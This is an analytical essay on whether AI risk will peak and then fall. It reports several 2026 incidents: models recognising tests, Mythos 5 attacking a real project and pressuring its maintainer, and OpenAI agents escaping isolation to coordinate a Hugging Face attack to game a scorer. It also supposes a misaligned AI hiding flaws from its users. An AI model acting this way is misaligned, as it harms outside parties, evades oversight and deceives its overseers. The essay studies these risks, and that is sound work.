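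Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from its models, even though many of its test results have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models in the summer of 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* for Sonnet 5 (June 2026) still rated the risk from that model as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. By September, the rating for Mythos 5.1 was "low rather than very low", and the rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was also low. Anthropic attributes the September change to greater uncertainty after a series of incidents that summer, so the change does not by itself show that the models had become more dangerous.

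### Models that suspect a test

The falling rates would be more reassuring if models behaved the same way outside tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

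Whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test could greatly change what the test results mean. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 3.1 percent of all scenarios, it must do so in about 78 percent of the ones where it suspects nothing (3.1 divided by 4). If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 3.1 percent in both groups. The 96 and 3.1 percent figures come from different tests, so neither 78 nor 3.1 percent is an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in the real world. But a model that nearly always suspects a test can have a low overall rate of misbehavior and still misbehave often when it doesn't suspect one.

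However, suspicion does not always improve behaviour. In July 2026, AISI ran a security test of Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and the model's safeguards against hacking disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

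Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also mentioned more often that this was a test. Developers may have made the models safer, or the models may have become better at recognising this kind of test, and the attack rate alone doesn't show which. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the alignment benchmark results companies report are also hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

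Records of real use are better evidence about ordinary behaviour than sandbox tests. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. Anthropic found no long-term deception or openly malicious acts. But these findings cover only what the monitoring detected, and AISI finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

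### The incidents of summer 2026

AISI's test was one of several in 2026 in which agents acted against real people or companies. The largest began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks found a way to exchange messages while looking for ways to cheat.

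OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, work at its offices for a total of six days to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents sharing more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

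Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) adds that 533 agents were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and that more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but took part because it might help the other agents.

That makes the low failure rates in the sandbox test less reassuring. If each of 100 agents independently has a 3.1 percent chance of exploiting an opening, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one will. At 39 percent each, it is practically certain. When one agent can share what it finds with hundreds of others, cutting the individual rate twelvefold may hardly change the outcome.

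The attack shared several steps with a loss of control. Agents got around their isolation, pursued a joint plan that no person had given them, researched how to falsify records of their actions, and broke into an outside company. But they sought a better test score rather than lasting power, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to falsify records to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

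It is less clear what ended the attack. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs had finished and the attack had produced little that would help them cheat. METR did not know why so many runs ended at about the same time, which makes it even harder to judge how close the attack came to something worse.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Nine days later, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic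 judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Believing they were in a simulation may have made these models less careful.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Many of the year's known incidents therefore surfaced in the summer partly because companies started looking then.

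These searches also show that a failure rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and three incidents among those is a rate of about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth incident, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in that larger set is a rate of about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because few of the additional transcripts gave the model any route to a real target. The more relevant figure is how often a model misuses such a route when it has one.

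### What changed afterwards

All three organisations slowed or stopped some of their work. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. The pause, which the company announced on August 18, stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for reaching goals, for two weeks. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access.

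OpenAI (2026) describes its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra. AISI suspended its riskiest security tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests.

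Some of this looks like learning from failure. One company's disclosure led another to find incidents it had missed, OpenAI gave outside researchers access during its own investigation, and the organisations paused risky work while they fixed the problems. The sandbox results improved in the same months, which would make sense if Anthropic had corrected the behaviour behind the incidents.

But most of the announced changes reduce an agent's opportunities to fail without making it less likely to fail when it has one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack, better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's second pause came only a month after it announced the first, again after an AI system had reached something it was not supposed to.

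Fixing the inclination requires knowing where it came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later walked back this claim. Correcting the configuration is enough if that was the whole problem, but if training had also made the models reckless, a more capable model might find its own way out of a correctly configured test.

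### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any misalignment that does exist.

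In its October review, METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of the first claim, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

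If risk is low because models probably can't cause a catastrophe yet, that cannot support the prediction that risk will fall later, because developers are working to make models more capable. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. The total risk is 0.1 percent. If later models are 90 percent likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 9 percent. The chance that a capable model would try and get past the safeguards is 10 percent in this example. Developers would have to reduce it to about 0.1 percent to keep the total risk at 0.1 percent, and reduce it further for the total risk to fall.

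Anthropic acknowledged in its report that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A few weeks later, it described Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is so immature that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right about the models of July 2026, but it is little evidence about models ten generations later, when the risk would have to be much lower for the time of perils hypothesis to hold.

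### Does AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Safety research has to move quickly if alignment and safeguards are to replace AI systems' limited ability as the main protection. AI is already speeding up AI research in general. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks without help. When researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

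Estimates differ on how much AI is speeding up AI development. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

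These figures don't show whether safety research has sped up as much as capability research. OpenAI measures research output in lines of code, numbers of experiments and an index of model capability, none of which measures safety. Suppose AI speeds up capability research by a factor of 1.9, so that a year's progress takes a little over six months. If safety research speeds up by the same factor, each new model arrives after as much safety work as before. If it speeds up by a factor of only 1.3, a year's worth of capability progress comes with about eight months' worth of safety work.

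OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. The company hopes to build such a researcher by March 2028. However, Kahn reports that OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned systems that improve themselves.

Some safety work is already possible only because of AI. After an automated first pass through the 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, far too many for people to read. METR's investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

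Both cases also show the limits of this help. METR described its AI analysts as "often-unreliable", and Anthropic's first automated search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Safety research may be especially hard to hand over to AI because it often lacks a clear test of success. It is harder to check an argument that a model has no hidden goals than to check that a program runs faster or that a benchmark score has risen. When the Hugging Face agents could not complete their tasks, they put enormous effort into making it look as if they had. If AI systems did the same with an alignment problem, people might believe the problem was solved when it was not.

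In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, shifted from trying to explain them fully to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

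These tools could make the next few generations of models safer. A lasting fall in risk would require them, or other safeguards, to keep up with every later generation too. In October 2026, AISI thought safeguards were falling further behind capabilities in several areas. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that recent progress in capabilities has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

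## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

Even if some AI systems stay dangerous, the hazard could fall if the world becomes harder to damage. Whether it does depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend to cause harm relative to what defenders must spend to prevent it. AI makes both sides more capable, so anyone who expects the hazard to peak needs to explain why attackers would gain first and defenders later.

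### Why attackers might gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that spending helps defenders most once they can afford to close every gap. One of their examples is a country that builds a wall along its border. An invader can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which an attacker can find A and the defenders can find D, each searching at random. A flaw that the attacker has found and the defenders have missed is called a zero day. The expected number of zero days is

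S = A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. Take a program with 1,000 flaws and two sides that search equally hard. If each finds 100, the attacker ends up with 90 zero days. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250, which is the peak. At 900 each the number is back to 90, and at 1,000 it is zero. An attacker who searches four times as hard as the defenders does far better at first, with 750 zero days when the defenders have found 250 flaws, but still ends up with none once the defenders have found them all.

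Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this rise and fall:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with too little cover.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at any of them.

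Missile defence probably does not allow full coverage. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, twenty get through. Interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid barrier, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more.

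The software model gives more reason for hope, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, the defenders do better than the formula implies. It also assumes that searching never gets harder. If searches increasingly turn up flaws that the searcher already knows, the attacker's number of zero days still peaks at 250 but then falls slowly. After 3,000 searches by each side, the attacker would still have about 47.

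### A stock of flaws that never empties

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, and that a flaw is harmless once the defenders have found it. Real software differs on both points. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and each month its developers remove 20 percent of them and add 10 more by writing new code. After t months, the number left is

50 + 950 × 0.8^t

In this calculation, the number of flaws is 299 after six months, 115 after a year and 54 after two years. It never falls below 50, because at that level the developers add flaws as fast as they remove them.

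The floor equals the number of flaws added each month divided by the share removed. If AI lets developers write code five times as fast, with the same number of flaws per line, the floor rises from 50 to 250. If AI also doubles the share they remove, the floor is 125. The developers would then be fixing flaws faster than before, but the program would still have more flaws than it would have had without AI. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, warns that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to check it has not improved as quickly.

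Slow updates add a separate danger, because attackers can compare the old code with a published fix and work out what was wrong. In the example, fixes for about 931 of the original 1,000 flaws are now public, and a device that nobody has updated for a year still has those flaws. Its owner would have been safer if nobody had found them.

Fast discovery of flaws can make risk rise and then fall, even for people who keep their software up to date. If everyone installs fixes a month late, about 200 publicly known flaws are open to attack in the first month of the clean-up, compared with about 10 once the stock of flaws has fallen to its lowest level.

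AI also makes published fixes more useful to attackers. Mozilla has found signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese AI model, can use Firefox patches to work out how to attack older versions of the browser, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

### Is software running out of flaws?

Before AI could do much of this work, the stock of old flaws shrank slowly. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found that 62 percent of the vulnerabilities reported were already present at the start. People reported these old flaws less and less often, but it took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported, which means about 2 percent of the stock was removed each month. At that rate, with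 ten new flaws a month, the stock would level off at around 450 instead of 50.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both of these well-maintained projects became more secure with time, though newer code was not necessarily better than older code. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* covered a wider range of projects and found no clear rise or fall in security bugs overall, although some projects had strong upward or downward trends.

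AI has since made the search much faster. The most detailed record is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

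In a passage quoted by The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla described the defects in its browser as finite and predicted that defenders would find them all. If that is right, the monthly count should eventually fall, even as the search tools improve. The figures so far do not clearly show a fall. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Firefox 150 fixed 316 that Mozilla had found itself, but Mozilla began releasing new versions more often in September. If versions now come out twice as often, 167 per version is about the same monthly pace as in April.

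Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now issues a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds, instead of grouping them. They warn that the number of published vulnerabilities is not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to publish the ones they discover themselves.

A better test would be how often two independent searches find the same flaws. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws in the program, so the program probably contained about 400. If later searches mostly turned up flaws that developers already knew about, the supply of undiscovered flaws would be nearly exhausted. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox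 Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found 81 more flaws after months of intensive searching by Mozilla. That suggests the supply is not exhausted, although some of the 81 may have been in new code.

Developers can also make flaws less useful without finding them one by one. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to block a whole family of escapes from the browser's sandbox. In the logs of its AI searches, Mozilla later saw the models try these escapes many times and fail.

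### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

Firefox has a large paid staff, and more than 100 people contributed code to its clean-up, but many other projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In about a month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

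Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Of the 1,752 that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked, about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

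The number of patches was low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before disclosure had barely begun. Companies using a weaker model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Still, the 20 percent a month in the example above looks realistic only for organisations with the staff to check and install fixes.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why speed matters so much. In its model, a defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on responding to attacks, and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all the extra money into responding faster. Compared with spending only on finding flaws, this cuts the expected time that a system stays compromised by about 60 percent and the defender's total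 cost by almost 40 percent. The exact figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration.

Organisations with weak security may be the worst affected. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that attackers have had more vulnerabilities available than they could exploit. A small hospital with outdated software may have been safe mainly because criminals were busy elsewhere. If AI lets them attack many more targets at once, the hospital loses this protection even if its software stays the same.

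### What a proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof can show that software has no flaws of a precisely defined kind, which searching for flaws can never do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such work has historically taken experts years.

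Anthropic started with existing test programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the expected results of 239 of these tests as mathematical statements about the compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs that each program would exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. A small, separate program called a proof checker verified every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way that the random tests had missed.

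The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the 239 programs use, running as a single thread on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Most computers use other chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar end-to-end proof for a program on x86, a chip design that is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

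The proofs also do not show that a library does its job correctly. A program could exit normally after giving the wrong answer or showing one user's files to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that mistakes in a program's logic rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule out these mistakes, someone has to state exactly what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing these specifications becomes the bottleneck.

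Proofs are still the best reason to think the floor could come down. Developers who repeat a proof after every change can stop a whole class of flaws from returning, so they add fewer new ones. If AI made this routine, important software could become much safer than it was before AI.

### Have attackers gained already?

Attackers were getting faster before the current models arrived. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reached $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Much of that came from fraud that did not require breaking into a computer, and the total doesn't show how much AI contributed.

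Serious attacks have continued in 2026. In October, Security NEXT reported US government warnings that attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Neither warning shows that the attackers used AI. The break-ins by AI agents during tests that summer are better evidence that AI can carry out attacks, but they provide little evidence of how much criminals have gained from it.

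The evidence therefore fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, in which both sides become more capable and neither has covered every gap. Risk is most likely to peak and then fall for well-maintained software, although no data yet show a fall. There is no reason to expect a fall for devices that nobody updates.

### Biology has no general patch

Nobody can rewrite the human body to remove its weaknesses, as developers can with software. The nearest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine, which usually protects against only one pathogen or a few related ones. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Health services then had to vaccinate billions of people.

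Having better AI than attackers may not be enough to protect defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model.

The best direct evidence on what AI adds is a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI help or with only the internet. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Pooled results for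 individual tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's judgements are about when to add safeguards, so they don't contradict the trial, but they suggest that the danger has grown since.

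### Stopping an outbreak without curing it

Defenders can stop an epidemic without making everyone immune, because it shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Several partial defences can together be enough. Suppose each case of a new airborne disease would normally lead to three more. If cleaner indoor air halves transmission and good masks cut the rest by 40 percent, the number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. These defences work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones.

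Some of the technology is promising. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) tested lamps whose ultraviolet light kills microbes and appears to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal light. The lamps removed over 98 percent of the live bacteria from the air, even though the researchers kept releasing more. But this result may not hold in a crowded school, and few buildings have such lamps. Reusable respirators already work well and can be stored for years, but they protect a society only if essential workers have them before an outbreak begins.

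Early detection would give people more time to use these defences. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater to look for unfamiliar pathogens. If infections double every three and a half days, finding an outbreak a week earlier means a quarter as many people are infected when the response begins. But wastewater monitoring is still patchy, and it does little good unless people act on its warnings.

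Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences with software, which developers can patch. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed some dangerous AI-redesigned proteins, and that upgraded tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Even perfect software wouldn't catch dangerous orders placed with suppliers that didn't use it.

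Biological risk could therefore also peak and then fall if governments and building owners install enough protection. Better AI will not achieve this by itself, because most of the work is buying, installing and maintaining equipment. Until then, wider access to capable models could keep raising the risk.

### The case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people should deliberately speed up defensive technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this idea "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defensive and decentralised. He argued that some technologies make it easier to protect people while others make it easier to harm or control them, and that markets alone won't produce enough of the protective kind. His examples include cleaner air, secure software and better ways to check information. Such tools would let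 people defend themselves without giving a central authority the power to watch everyone, which he sees as a danger in itself.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly concludes that, in computer security, asking whether attackers or defenders are ahead is probably not very useful, because the aim should be to help defenders either way.

The main objection is that many tools help attackers as well as defenders. The OpenAI model that found 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes also wrote 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. If attackers get a tool that searches for vulnerabilities before defenders do, they can use it to find flaws to exploit.

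Defenders can still benefit from a tool like this if they get a head start. In the example above, six months of exclusive access would reduce the number of flaws from 1,000 to 299 before attackers began searching. Project Glasswing was an attempt to provide such a head start, although Anthropic expected many other companies to develop similar models soon. Air disinfection, respirators and proofs of correctness are safer investments because they help defenders much more than attackers, no matter who has them first.

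Some people doubt that technology changes the balance much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that deaths from conflict show no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that conflict deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, strongly favour attackers, but fear of retaliation has kept states from using them since 1945. A stable average over several centuries is also weak evidence about a catastrophe that would happen only once.

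### When the AI runs the defences

All of this concerns people who misuse AI, or an AI system that attacks from outside. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. A misaligned AI searching for flaws on their behalf could report most of them and hide the rest. If it hid 5 percent of 1,000 flaws, it would have 50 zero days, while its users saw the other 950 fixed. It might not need the zero days, because its users would already have given it passwords and the authority to change their systems.

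Independent searches would help, especially if they used models with different training. Machine-checked proofs help more, because a sound checker rejects false proofs even if the AI that wrote them is untrustworthy. The AI could still prove something less useful than its users think, so people would have to understand the specification. They would also have to trust the checker.

Physical protection against disease, such as respirators, works whether a person or an AI system released the pathogen. But neither respirators nor secure software would stop people from handing control to an AI system that only appears trustworthy. The offence–defence argument therefore gives some reason to expect the risk from misuse to fall, at least where defenders keep up. It does not establish that the risk of losing control will fall unless the defenders' AI systems are trustworthy.

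## How did other dangerous technologies become safer?

Losing control of an AI system would most likely begin as an accident, because hardly any developer wants to build a system nobody can control. People have made several other accident-prone technologies much safer. Steam boilers and airliners are the most encouraging cases, and their records show how long the improvement took and what may have caused it.

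### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure inside exceeds what the metal can bear, either because the pressure has risen too far or because the metal has corroded, cracked or overheated. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combined records of explosions on western American steamboats with estimates of how far people travelled. Its figures imply that explosions per person-mile fell by about 95 percent and deaths per person-mile by 85 percent between 1825–29 and 1856–60.

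But travel grew thirtyfold over the same period, so deaths rose from 88 in the first five years to about 400 in the last five, even though each passenger was much safer per mile. Boats had also become larger, and the average explosion killed 16 people instead of five. Total AI risk could similarly rise even as each use of AI becomes safer.

Steamboat explosions per mile were already falling before any law had much effect. Congress passed the first federal safety regulation in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people. The law set no standard for inspections, boat owners paid the inspectors, and Langlois and colleagues found no sign that it worked. A second law, in 1852, required yearly pressure tests and licensed engineers. In Langlois and colleagues' main regression, explosions per mile were about 65 percent lower after this law than the existing trend would predict. That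 result comes from only 36 yearly observations, and other changes may explain part of it, such as new pumps that kept boilers full of water while boats were docked.

Research may have helped more than regulation. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to blow up test boilers in a quarry. Its experiments disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few engineers learned of the results until a government report summarised them in 1849. The results still applied because the basic design of steamboat engines had hardly changed since the late 1830s.

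British factory boilers also became safer. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that explosions killed about 71 people a year in the 1860s and 33 a year in 1881–85, although steam power use was growing quickly. Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain. Manufacturers had begun to use mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron. Private associations inspected boilers, but in 1870 they covered fewer than a fifth of them. Injured workers rarely won compensation, and Parliament did not provide for official inquiries into all explosions until 1882, when the worst years were over.

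In the United States, insurers had a financial reason to prevent boiler explosions. According to Munich Re, many factory owners in the 1850s assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections. Frank Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that about half of all premiums went to inspection. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous.

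Even so, progress was slow. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the 1880s. The United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state adopted safety rules soon afterwards. ASME completed a national code in 1914 and published it in 1915, with standards for construction and working pressure. State inspectors then formed the National Board to enforce "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". It is hard to tell how much the code itself improved safety, because steel and inspection were also improving and electric motors were replacing many small steam engines.

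### Commercial aviation

Airlines have a longer and more consistent record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the number of passenger deaths per boarding worldwide. The table uses their figures from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per 100 million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 286 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 133 |
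| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 77 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 37 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 13 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7 |

The risk of flying fell 39-fold, or by about 7 percent a year. Total deaths also fell, unlike steamboat deaths. Airline accidents killed well over a thousand people in a typical year of the 1970s but an average of 198 a year in 2021–25, even though airlines now carry many more passengers.

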